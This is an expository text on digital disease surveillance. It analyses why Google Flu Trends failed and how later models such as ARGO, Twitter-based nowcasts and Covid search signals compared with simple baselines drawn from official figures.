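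| Data | Weeks | Correlation with official ILI figures | Range across regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine regions, used for fitting | 128 per region | 0.90 on average | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Nine regions, held out | 42 per region | 0.97 on average | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Utah, held out | 42 | 0.90 | – |

The model did better on held-out data than on the data used to fit it, which is unusual. This is probably because the held-out weeks came mainly from one winter, so the estimates had to follow only one large rise and fall. The fitting data covered four winters, and one pair of coefficients had to suit them all. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. When they compared Google's estimates with the CDC's ILI figures over five seasons together, the regional correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, while in 2007–08 alone they averaged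 0.97.

That winter also had an unusually clear peak. ILI reached 6.0% of visits, according to the CDC's *Influenza Activity* summary of the season, compared with peaks of 3.2% to 5.4% in the previous three. The result of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that searches followed the course of one strong flu season, but it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than in the years used to fit it.

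The team also ran preliminary versions live during the 2007–08 season and sent the estimates to the CDC every week. These versions picked up a sharp rise in the Mid-Atlantic region in early February and the peak that followed. Finelli told CIDRAP News that the two sets of figures "tracked very, very closely".

However, the final model differed from the one that ran live. A draft paper posted at the launch in November 2008 described 53 search terms and a separate model for each region, with a correlation of 0.85 for Utah. The published version had 45 queries, one model and a correlation of 0.90. The researchers excluded the 42 held-out weeks from query selection and fitting. But they had already seen how earlier versions performed in that season when they settled on the final design, so the test was somewhat less independent than one on an unseen season.

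### What the test did not cover

The CDC provided no regional figures for weeks outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues left those weeks out when they fitted and tested the model. The model still produced estimates for them, which the paper calls "unvalidated". The test therefore could not show how often the model would indicate an outbreak in a summer week with little flu. It also could not show how people would search during a flu pandemic, because none occurred between 2003 and 2008.

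The paper did not compare the model with a projection from past CDC figures either. Carrying forward the 5.7% from early February 2008 would have come within about 0.3 percentage points of the season's peak, which arrived within two weeks. This method would have done worse during a steep rise, so one case doesn't show how accurate it would have been overall. But in Goel's later comparison, predictions from two earlier CDC figures were slightly more accurate than those from searches, which suggests that a projection from past figures would have been hard to beat.

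Correlation also doesn't measure errors in level. If every estimate had been 50% too high, the correlation would have been the same. An average error in percentage points would have revealed such a problem, which became important when the service later overestimated flu.

Other infections also cause fever and coughs, so not everyone with ILI has flu. In studies that tested patients with ILI during the flu season, between 20% and 70% had flu. Ortiz and colleagues therefore compared both Google's estimates and the CDC's ILI figures with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for flu.

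| Period | Google's estimates and positive tests | CDC's ILI figures and positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 season | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2007–08 season | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| All five seasons, 2003–08 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Some of the shortfall in these national correlations comes from using ILI as the outcome, since even doctors' reports reached only 0.85 overall, and the rest comes from the searches. In 2007–08, the season of the held-out test, searches followed confirmed flu almost as well as doctors' reports did. They did much worse in 2003–04, when flu was early and severe, which Ortiz and colleagues suggest may have changed how people searched. A test on that season would have shown that searches followed flu less closely in an unusual year.

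### The authors' warnings

Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, "panic and concern among healthy individuals" could increase flu searches and make the estimates too high. An unusual event, such as the recall of a popular cold remedy, could also cause a false alert. The draft paper added that media coverage of Google Flu Trends might change how people searched.

Suppose that 2% of doctor visits are for ILI and the level is not changing, but a news story leads healthy people to search until the query fraction doubles from 0.5% to 1%. With the illustrative coefficients, the model would estimate ILI at 3.9%, well above the 2.2% that the CDC treated as the limit of normal in 2007–08. The formula treats these searches the same as those of people who are ill. Polgreen and colleagues had raised the same concern about news stories and celebrity illnesses, but expected such surges to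 be short and easy to recognise.

Ginsberg and colleagues recommended using the system to prompt further investigation, and did not intend it to replace doctors' reports or laboratory tests. The CDC planned to use it this way. Finelli said that staff would look at the estimates daily or several times a week, discuss any unusual signal with Google, and then contact the state and local health departments concerned.

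## Why Google Flu Trends failed and how later models corrected it

In the spring of 2009, within six months of its launch, Google Flu Trends produced estimates that were far too low during the first non-winter flu outbreak it covered. Its designers had warned that in a pandemic, worry among healthy people might push the estimates too high. The estimates did run too high almost four years later, but in an ordinary flu season.

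### The missed wave of 2009

In late April 2009, doctors found a new strain of H1N1 flu ("swine flu") in an outbreak in Queens, New York, and visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) jumped across much of the United States. From May to August, Google's national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up how far Google's estimates and the CDC's figures each rose above their seasonal norms during this wave. Google's total was about 3% of the CDC's. In New York City, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

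Correlation alone would not have revealed the failure. During the wave, the R-squared between Google's estimate and ILI in New York was 0.78, because the two rose and fell at similar times. But Google's estimate rose by only half a percentage point for every ten points that ILI rose.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, traces the model's error in 2009 partly to its choice of queries. Nearly half the search volume in the original model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms. These searches had risen and fallen with flu in earlier winters, but in 2009 people made fewer of them than the earlier pattern would suggest. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed doctor visits closely. People with mild illness also went to the doctor more readily in the first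 weeks of the pandemic, which raised the CDC's figure without a matching rise in flu.

Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009. It used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of their volume, up from 8%. For the spring wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation with the CDC's figures of 0.95 for the new model and 0.29 for the old one. But Google had fitted the new model to data from that wave, so the 0.95 doesn't show that it could have detected the outbreak. The autumn wave was a fairer test, because the new model was running live for most of it. It did very well nationally, with an R-squared of 0.98, but its estimates for New York City rose and peaked three weeks too early.

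### Too high for two years

Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would update the model every year, but the company kept using the 2009 version until 2013. In *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of what went wrong, Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain that Google left the model unchanged because it had performed well.

Google's estimates became too high well before this drew much attention. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google's estimate was above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, Google put influenza-like illness at 2.86% of doctor visits, and the CDC put it at 1.74%. Google's estimate was about 65% too high, but the gap was only 1.1 percentage points because there was little flu that winter.

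The next winter's flu was early and fairly severe, and the gap grew to six points. Copeland and colleagues list the worst weeks, along with what two other models would have estimated. One is the same model refitted to data from 2003 to 2012, and the other is an *elastic net*, a regression that gives each query its own coefficient and shrinks the coefficients of less useful queries.

| Week starting | CDC | Google, live | Same model, refitted | Elastic net |
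|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

In the week of 13 January, Google's estimate was 2.3 times the CDC's figure. Google also got the timing of the epidemic wrong, which its team considered more important than the size. By Olson and colleagues' measure, the estimates signalled the start eight weeks early and the peak three weeks late, even though the R-squared for the season was 0.90.

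Even the elastic net would have been less accurate than simply repeating the CDC's figure from the week before. Over the last four weeks in the table, the elastic net was off by 1.2 points on average, while this simple baseline would have been off by about 0.6.

### Winter queries and the basketball story

One explanation is overfitting. Among 50 million candidate queries, some were bound to match the CDC's figures by luck or because they peak in winter. In Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer calls the model "part flu detector, and part winter detector". He adds that Google's team removed obviously spurious matches, such as searches for high school basketball, without explaining which ones or why.

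In the team's 2009 paper, the model's fit determined the cutoff of 45 queries. Basketball searches ranked below that cutoff, so nobody had to remove them by hand. The charge that the team weeded out queries arbitrarily therefore looks mistaken.

The more general criticism still holds, because a ranking based only on winter weeks can't separate searches about flu from other searches common in winter. Yang and colleagues in effect tested this with Google Correlate, a public tool that found the searches most closely matching a given series. When they gave it the CDC's figures up to March 2009, the matches included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When they extended the figures to May 2010, which added a pandemic that began in spring, most of the matches concerned flu.

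Overfitting to winter explains the 2009 failure well but the errors of 2011 to 2013 poorly. Google had fitted the revised model to out-of-season flu as well, and badly chosen queries should have caused errors in the revised model's first two winters.

### Media alarm

Copeland and colleagues at Google argue that the model failed because heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried people to search. The system already had "spike detectors" to discard sudden surges in searches, but the team had designed them for the usual effect of a news story, which lasts three to seven days, so they missed a surge that lasted all season.

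News can distort the estimates. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately. Cook and colleagues left two weeks in spring 2009 out of their accuracy figures because of "tremendous media attention". But the best-known alarm of the 2012–13 season, New York State's declaration of a public health emergency on 12 January, came too late to have started the overestimate. That was the last day of a week in which Google's estimate was already more than double the CDC's figure.

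Lazer and colleagues object that media alarm doesn't explain why the estimates were already 65% too high a year earlier. They add that the 2009 model performed well despite coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, which was probably at least as heavy. The bird flu example is weak because Google had used those years to fit the model. The swine flu example is better because the model was running live in autumn 2009. Google's chart of news coverage can't settle the matter because it seems to contain no data from before mid-2010.

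The table above shows that refitting the same kind of model to data up to 2012 would have cut its average error over the five weeks from 4.6 points to 2.4. The news coverage was the same in both cases, so roughly half the error came from using a three-year-old formula. Media alarm could account for some or all of the rest.

### Changes to Google's search page

The relationship between searches and flu had therefore changed since 2009. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search service were responsible. They use the term *algorithm dynamics* for the way changes to a service alter the data it produces. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches. Someone who looked up flu might then click on a suggested search about treatments, which would add to the count of flu searches without anyone else being ill. In February 2012 Google reported that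 it had also begun offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough.

The first date fits well, since the long run of overestimates began that August. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also tended to be high when Google's estimates were too high. The second change came too late to explain the error in January 2012.

This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders couldn't count how many of the extra searches came from suggestions. Any other lasting change in how people searched would have produced the same pattern. But the explanation fits both the early start of the errors and the benefit of refitting, which media alarm alone does not.

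### The cost of ignoring the CDC's figures

Whatever caused the errors, they persisted because Google used the CDC's figures only to fit the formula, not to correct its later estimates. If one week's estimate was 50% too high, the formula did not adjust the next week's to account for it. Lazer and colleagues call this decision *big data hubris*, meaning the use of large new data sets as a substitute for traditional data when they should be a supplement to it.

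Their alternative was a regression that takes in Google's estimate and also learns from its recent mistakes:

ILI this week = *a* + *b*₁ × Google's estimate + *b*₂ × CDC figure two weeks ago + *b*₃ × Google's error two weeks ago + *b*₄ × Google's error three weeks ago + an adjustment for the week of the year.

Google's errors tended to persist, so an overestimate two weeks ago was a reason to lower the current estimate. The baseline used only the week of the year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. An earlier analysis by the same group gives the average errors on held-out weeks up to September 2013. The last column gives the skill score.

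| Estimate | Average error (percentage points) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | −56 |
| Lagged CDC figures (baseline) | 0.311 | 0 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 25 |

Google's estimates alone had an error 56% larger than a forecast based on older CDC figures without any search data. Adding Google's estimates to those figures would have cut that forecast's error by 25%, so the searches still contained useful information in the years when Google Flu Trends was at its worst.

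Google replaced the model in 2013 and again in 2014. Copeland and colleagues announced that the 2013 version corrected for news coverage and used the elastic net, but Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, says that Google retrained the model using the original method. The 2013 version was an improvement, but it still overestimated the winter's peak by about 30%. In its first 30 weeks, its average error was 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for lagged CDC figures, a difference that could be due to chance. Lazer and colleagues found that their combined regression would have reduced the error to 0.085.

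The 2014 model finally used CDC figures during the season, as outside researchers had recommended. It ran publicly for less than a year. In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop running its own site and give the search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC. Google told MobiHealthNews that doubts about accuracy were not the reason (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

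The old estimates remained available to download, but anyone who uses them should check which model produced them. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for past years contained those of the original 2008 model. For one week in September 2009, the file listed 1.5%, while the live service had given 4.3%.

### ARGO

Outside researchers had already begun to rebuild the method. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, proposed a version that used new CDC reports as they arrived and chose its queries automatically. Yang, Santillana and Kou then developed ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Its equation is

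*y*ₜ = *μ* + (*α*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *α*₅₂*y*ₜ₋₅₂) + (*β*₁*X*₁,ₜ + … + *β*₁₀₀*X*₁₀₀,ₜ) + error.

Here *y*ₜ is the logit of the ILI share in week *t*, and *μ* is a constant. The first bracket contains the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks, and the second contains the logarithms of this week's search volumes for 100 queries. Google's original model added all its queries into one number, whereas ARGO gives each query its own coefficient, so a query that stops following flu can lose its influence without affecting the others.

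Yang and colleagues refit the equation every week, using only the latest 104 weeks of data. So two years after a change to the search page, the window contains no data from before the change.

This creates a problem, because 104 weeks are too few to estimate 153 coefficients. Ordinary regression could match the past perfectly in many different ways, most of them useless for the next week. ARGO therefore chooses the coefficients that make the following total as small as possible:

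sum of squared errors + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of all the *α*s and *β*s).

The second part is a penalty on large coefficients, called an L1 penalty or *lasso*. When the inputs are unrelated to one another, it moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40, and one of 0.04 becomes exactly zero, which drops that input from the model. The researchers set *λ*, which controls the strength of the penalty, by testing different values on parts of the training data. On average, ARGO kept only 14 of the 100 queries in a given week. It often gave the basketball and holiday searches no weight, so nobody had to decide whether to remove them.

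### What ARGO gained

The test ran from March 2009 to July 2015 and assumed that the CDC's figure for the previous week was available. The next table gives each model's average error as a multiple of the error from repeating that figure, so anything below 1 is an improvement. The autoregressive model used the CDC's last three weekly figures.

| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Autoregressive model | Autoregressive model plus Google's estimate |
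|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.65 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2010–11 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 2011–12 | 0.75 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 2012–13 | 0.65 | 5.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 2013–14 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 2014–15 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The simple rule of repeating last week's figure had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for ARGO. In 2012–13, Google's error was five times the rule's, while ARGO's was about a third smaller than the rule's. ARGO still overreacted to the surge in searches, but it placed the peak one week late, compared with about four weeks late for Google by this paper's count. At the start of the 2009 pandemic, ARGO's first estimate was too low because the past figures showed no sign of an outbreak. The following week, the model gave more weight to searches, which corrected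 the error.

Adding Google's finished estimate to an autoregressive model helped much less, and it noticeably increased the error in two of the seasons. Lazer and colleagues had found a bigger gain from combining the two, but their baseline used CDC figures that were a week older, and their regression also corrected for Google's past errors.

It is harder to say how much of ARGO's gain came from searches. Its error was 30% lower than the autoregressive model's, but it also used a year of past figures instead of three weeks, and the comparison doesn't include a version without searches. The week-to-week changes are more informative. Changes in ARGO's estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with changes in the CDC's figures, compared with 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and only 0.39 for the autoregressive model. Searches were evidently good at showing whether flu was rising or falling, even when they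 gave the wrong level, and past figures supplied the level.

These results come from a retrospective test by ARGO's designers, who knew how each season had turned out. When they repeated the test with the CDC's unrevised figures, the results barely changed. Because Google Trends values vary from one download to the next, they also repeated it with data downloaded on 25 different days in April 2015, and ARGO's average error remained the lowest.

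### Later reappraisals

Most early critics compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) repeated the comparison using a newly released archive of the CDC's first figures, which are the data a forecaster would have had. They corrected Google's estimates with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the CDC's figures for the latest three weeks and Google's estimates for the current week and the three before it. The errors below cover the whole country and its ten health regions. They are squared before averaging, so large misses count heavily.

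| Season | Forecast from CDC figures alone | Google alone | Google, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

Outside the 2012–13 season, the correction cut Google's error by 44%. The corrected estimates also had 29% less error than CDC figures alone, a comparison a user would care more about. In 2012–13 the correction removed 89% of Google's error. Kandula and Shaman take this as evidence that simple means could have prevented the extreme failure. They are right, but the corrected estimates were still 43% worse that season than a forecast that ignored searches.

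In four of the five seasons, the CDC's first figures for a given week were closer to the final ones than the corrected estimates were, although they arrived about a week later. The paper's tables therefore don't support its additional claim that the corrected estimates were more accurate than those first figures.

The extra week of data also improved true forecasts. Over all five seasons, adding the corrected estimates reduced squared error by 25% for forecasts two weeks ahead and 19% for those four weeks ahead.

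*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested the "recency heuristic", a rule which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015 the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. On the weeks for which the first published figures survive, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule needs last week's figure, which the CDC published on Fridays. Earlier in the week a forecaster would have had to use an older figure, whereas Google updated its estimate daily.

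The researchers conclude that simple rules can beat complex models when conditions change quickly. In her reply, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle argues that they confuse simplicity with adaptability. ARGO's results support her objection. It is far more complex than either rival, but it adjusts every week, and its average error was 35% lower than that of repeating the last figure. The recency heuristic shows that Google's service, used alone, was worse than a one-line rule, but it doesn't test whether searches can improve on that rule when a model uses both.

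*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* uses a model that keeps re-estimating how current flu levels relate to Google's estimates and to past levels. Adding Google's estimates reduced the average error on held-out weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how many past weeks the researchers used for fitting. Because the range is so wide, a forecaster needs to choose that number of weeks before looking at the test results.

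Search data also help less when official figures arrive quickly. New York City's health department receives emergency department data within about a day, as quickly as Google could produce an estimate. Olson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the health department, found those data more accurate than Google's estimates.

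## Forecasting outbreaks with posts, news reports and Covid-era search data

Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu there was in the current week. Health officials may also want to detect a new disease or predict hospital admissions three weeks ahead, and these tasks need different signals. Detecting a new outbreak means finding a few unusual cases among millions of ordinary ones. Search counts are of little use for this because a handful of patients barely changes them, but a single news story about unexplained pneumonia may be enough. Estimating the size of a known outbreak requires a signal that rises and falls with the number of people who are ill, such as searches for symptoms. Forecasting the coming weeks also requires some idea of how epidemics grow and decline, which usually comes from past official figures.

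How a system should be judged also depends on its task. A nowcast or forecast still has to be more accurate than a projection from past figures, but a warning of a new outbreak is useful if it comes before the official announcement and the system doesn't raise too many false alarms.

### Separating sick people from talk about sickness

A simple count of tweets that mention flu includes both tweets from people in bed with it and tweets that share articles about flu vaccines. *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) uses the term "chatter" for messages about flu that don't concern an actual infection. News coverage increases chatter, which makes estimates based on tweets less accurate.

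The system that Paul and colleagues used to nowcast flu removes chatter in three steps. One statistical model estimates from a tweet's content whether it is about health. A second identifies which health tweets are about flu, and a third identifies which flu tweets report an infection rather than just awareness that flu is going around. The models learned only from the messages, not from past flu figures, so they could not select a topic just because it peaks in winter, as Google's ranking of queries could.

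Tweets improved forecasts as well as nowcasts. The researchers refitted their model with and without the Twitter estimate for each number of weeks ahead. The errors below are in percentage points of doctor visits, averaged over three seasons. Both models used the CDC's figures as first published.

| Weeks ahead (0 = nowcast) | CDC figures only | With tweets | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 29.6% |
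| 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 20.2% |

A forecast two weeks ahead with tweets was slightly more accurate than a forecast one week ahead without them. According to the paper's abstract, tweets add two to four weeks of lead time, but its results support only one or two weeks for forecasts up to seven weeks ahead. The apparent gain at ten weeks may be luck. At that range, the baseline was no more accurate than the average of past years, which was off by about 1.07 points, and three seasons are too few to establish that tweets in December contain information about February.

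The 2012–13 season is the most interesting because Google blamed heavy news coverage for its own failure that winter. Adding tweets to the CDC's figures cut the nowcast's error from 0.30 to 0.21 points, whereas adding Google's estimates in the same way raised it to 0.45. This is only one season, but it suggests that the filter removed much of the chatter.

### Covid searches and the news

Covid was a harder case because there were no past seasons to learn from, official counts depended on how many tests were available, and the disease dominated the news for months. Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, therefore built a search score without fitting it to case counts. They took 19 symptoms from a survey of 381 early British patients and weighted searches for each symptom by how common it was among them. They also included searches for the disease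 itself.

To allow for people who searched because they were worried rather than ill, they compared the score with the share of news articles that were about Covid:

1. Predict the next day's search score from the scores of the two days before.
2. Predict it again, adding the news share for that day and the two days before.
3. If the news makes the prediction more accurate, multiply the score by the second error divided by the first.

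For example, if the error falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the method keeps 80% of the score and attributes the other 20% to worry. The adjustment lowered scores by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks before and after their peaks, and by 3.3% at other times.

The ratio measures how much the news helps to predict searches, not the share of searches made by healthy people. When infections and coverage rise together, the news also helps to predict searches by the sick, so the method may remove some of the real signal. It may also miss steady worry, because the previous days' scores already reflect it. The correction is a reasonable attempt at a problem that search data alone cannot solve.

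The adjusted scores matched confirmed cases best when the researchers moved the case curve earlier, by an average of 16.7 days across seven countries. The shift ranged from 6 days in Australia to 31 in Canada. The researchers could find the best match only once they had both curves, so they were not forecasting cases 16.7 days ahead. Some of the gap also reflects how slowly health services tested people in spring 2020.

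Lampos and colleagues ran a true forecasting test on daily Covid deaths in eight countries, starting from 20 April 2020. The next table gives the average errors, which they scaled so that large countries would not dominate.

| Forecast | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model using past deaths | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| The same model with searches added | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Latest figure repeated | 0.187 | 0.266 |

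Adding searches cut the autoregressive model's error by about a third, which is the gain the paper emphasises. But without searches, that model was much worse than a baseline that repeated the latest figure. The model with searches was about 6% worse than that baseline at seven days and 5% better at 14 days, when it was more accurate in five of the eight countries. A modeller with so few weeks of data should probably have started with the repeated figure and tested whether searches improved on it.

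Search data were more useful where there was no good official series. Public Health England included the search scores in its weekly Covid reports while only hospital patients could get a test. It read a fall in the scores as an early sign that physical distancing was working.

The study also found that rarer symptoms, such as loss of smell, predicted cases better than cough, fatigue or fever. McDonald and colleagues similarly found that searches for loss of smell or taste were the only one of five signals to help on average when US cases were rising. They helped even though Google, for privacy reasons, published usable figures for an average of only about 105 of the 306 hospital regions. The researchers entered zero for the rest.

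Turning points were difficult for every model in that study. The central forecast tended to be too low when cases were rising and too high when they were falling. Although people notice symptoms before they get a positive test, the extra signals ran ahead of cases mainly when cases were level or falling, and much less when they were rising. Signals from medical insurance claims sometimes made forecasts considerably worse during upswings. Modellers therefore can't assume that a lead measured during a decline will be the same at the start of the next wave.

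The gains were also less clear for whole states than for hospital regions. McDonald and colleagues suggest that larger populations produce steadier counts, so past cases alone predict well. If so, extra signals are most useful where official case counts are noisy, provided the signals themselves aren't too sparse there.

### Warnings of the next wave

Warning that cases are about to rise may be easier than accurately predicting how many there will be. In *An Early Warning Approach to Monitor COVID-19 Activity with Multiple Digital Traces* (2020), Kogan, Clemente and colleagues looked for the start of each US state's first Covid wave in several signals. These included Google searches, tweets, doctors' searches on the clinical reference service UpToDate, fever readings from internet-connected thermometers, and a computer simulation of the epidemic.

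For each signal, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the latest 14 days and calculated the probability that the signal was not growing. They declared an upturn when this probability fell below 5%. They combined the signals by taking the harmonic mean of the probabilities, which is the number of probabilities divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Small values dominate this mean, so one strong signal can trigger the alert. For example, if one signal has a probability of 0.01 and three others have 0.5, the harmonic mean is 4/106, or about 0.04.

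The combined indicator turned upwards a median of 19.5 days before confirmed cases and 29 days before deaths. But it turned at the same time as "excess ILI", the number of doctor visits for influenza-like illness above what a normal flu season would produce. Kogan and colleagues calculated excess ILI from the CDC's existing reports, assuming a 10-day delay, so a careful reading of those reports in spring 2020 would have given a warning about as early. The CDC's figures are less dependable outside the flu season, when fewer ILI reports come in, and digital signals might have more of an advantage then.

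Tweets were the first signal to rise in 35 states. The keywords for selecting them included "panic buying", "masks" and "state of emergency", so the tweets measured alarm as well as illness. Searches for "fever" are more convincing, because they typically rose within three days of the thermometer readings.

The study could not measure false alarms. It covered a single wave, which reached much of the country within a few weeks, and the states were exposed to the same national news, so they were far from independent tests. The researchers had also chosen "fever", "covid" and "quarantine" from a long list of search terms as the most representative of the pandemic up to then.

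Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) carried out the missing test in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*. They followed 97 US counties from January 2020 to January 2022 and dated the start of each outbreak to the first week when the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, was almost certainly above one. They trained the system on each county's first outbreak, tested it on the remaining 367, and retrained it after each new one. An alarm counted as early if it came up to six weeks before the outbreak.

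The naive rule in the table raises an alarm whenever a county has more cases than the week before. The precision figures are calculated from the counts above them, with early and same-week alarms classed as correct.

| | Combined signals | Best single search ("How long does covid last?") | Naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, out of 367 | 254 | 237 | 337 |
| Alarms in the same week | 30 | 25 | 23 |
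| False alarms | 110 | 374 | 617 |
| Precision | 72% | 41% | 37% |

The naive rule gave more early warnings than the digital signals, but the combined signals gave far fewer false alarms. Switching from the combined signals to the naive rule would have added 83 early warnings and 507 false alarms, or about six false alarms for each extra warning. A health department should therefore prefer the naive rule only if it considers missing an early warning worse than about six false alarms.

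The six-week window makes every method look better. The counties had 464 outbreaks in two years, or roughly one every 22 weeks in each county, so an alarm on a random date would have had about a 30% chance of counting as correct. The combined signals were clearly better than that, but it is doubtful whether the naive rule was. A rule that required a larger rise in cases would have been a stronger and fairer baseline for judging how much the digital signals added.

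During the Omicron wave, the combined system gave early warning of 54 of 62 outbreaks. This is encouraging because the variant was new. However, Omicron spread through the whole country at about the same time, so the 62 outbreaks are little more than one event.

### Noticing a new disease

All of these systems tracked diseases that were already known. To detect a disease that has not yet been identified, health agencies rely mostly on written reports. ProMED, an email service run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, has expert moderators who select and comment on reports from readers and the press. Other systems automate the first reading. *Data and Digital Solutions to Support Surveillance Strategies* lists three that screen the world's media in many languages: HealthMap, Canada's GPHIN, and the World Health Organization's EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources).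 EPIWATCH, from the University of New South Wales, works similarly.

The software generally collects articles, searches them for disease names and symptom descriptions, and identifies the place each article is about. Analysts then decide which reports to follow up with local health officials. These systems look for outbreaks that have already begun, whereas Radinsky and Horvitz used old news of droughts to produce alerts about cholera outbreaks that might follow.

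People still have to check alerts because new outbreaks are so rare that most alerts are false. If one article in 10,000 concerned a real new threat and the software wrongly passed 1% of the others, analysts would receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. Better software reduces the number of articles analysts have to read, but someone still has to call the hospital to confirm an outbreak.

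Covid shows how much an alert's lead time depends on the date it is measured from. On 30 December 2019, ProMED and HealthMap both circulated reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the city's health commission announced the cluster the next day. The alerts came about one day before the announcement but weeks after the first patients fell ill. Doctors in Wuhan had already noticed the disease, and an internal notice about it had leaked online. News screening brought this information to foreign readers sooner.

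Several studies claim that online traces revealed Covid much earlier. *Modeling approaches for early warning and monitoring of pandemic situations* describes a study that compared tweets about pneumonia in several European countries in the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20, and found unusually many in the second winter, before the Covid outbreak. One earlier winter is a very weak baseline because pneumonia varies from year to year with flu and other infections. From January 2020, Europeans could also read about pneumonia in Wuhan. A convincing test would apply a threshold set in advance to ten or more winters, and count how often tweets exceeded it when no new disease had appeared.

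The Chinese evidence has a similar problem. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction* reviews studies of searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. One study found an average of 19.8 days between searches and confirmed cases, and another found warning signs up to 20 days before lockdown. But nobody could confirm a case until scientists had identified the virus and developed a test, in January 2020, so a long gap was inevitable. According to the review, people were also searching for news of the outbreak. The results show that public interest rose before the official counts did, but not that anyone watching the searches could have recognised a new disease before doctors reported it.

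### What the forecasting hubs show

The best evidence on forecasts of the coming weeks comes from forecasting hubs, because teams submit their predictions before the outcome is known. The CDC has run a flu hub, FluSight, since 2013. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports 46 forecasts from 36 groups in the round of 11 November 2026. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) describes a European hub, RespiCast, which has collected forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries since 2023.

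Since 2021, FluSight teams have forecast the weekly number of patients admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed flu, instead of the ILI share of doctor visits. This is a better measure of flu itself because it excludes patients who have a different virus. The teams use statistical models of past figures, machine learning, and simulations of how infection spreads. The CDC then takes the median of their forecasts to produce an ensemble forecast.

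Each team submits ranges as well as a central estimate, and the usual measure of accuracy is the *weighted interval score*, for which lower is better. For one range, the score is

*α* × width of the range + 2 × distance from the range to the actual figure,

where *α* is the chance the forecaster gives to a figure outside the range, and the distance is zero if the figure falls inside. Suppose a team gives an 80% range of 1,000 to 2,000 admissions, so that *α* is 0.2. If the actual number is 1,500, the score is 200, and if it is 2,300, the score is 800. A narrower range of 1,400 to 1,600 would score only 40 in the first case but 1,440 in the second. The full score combines several ranges, so a team does best by stating its uncertainty honestly.

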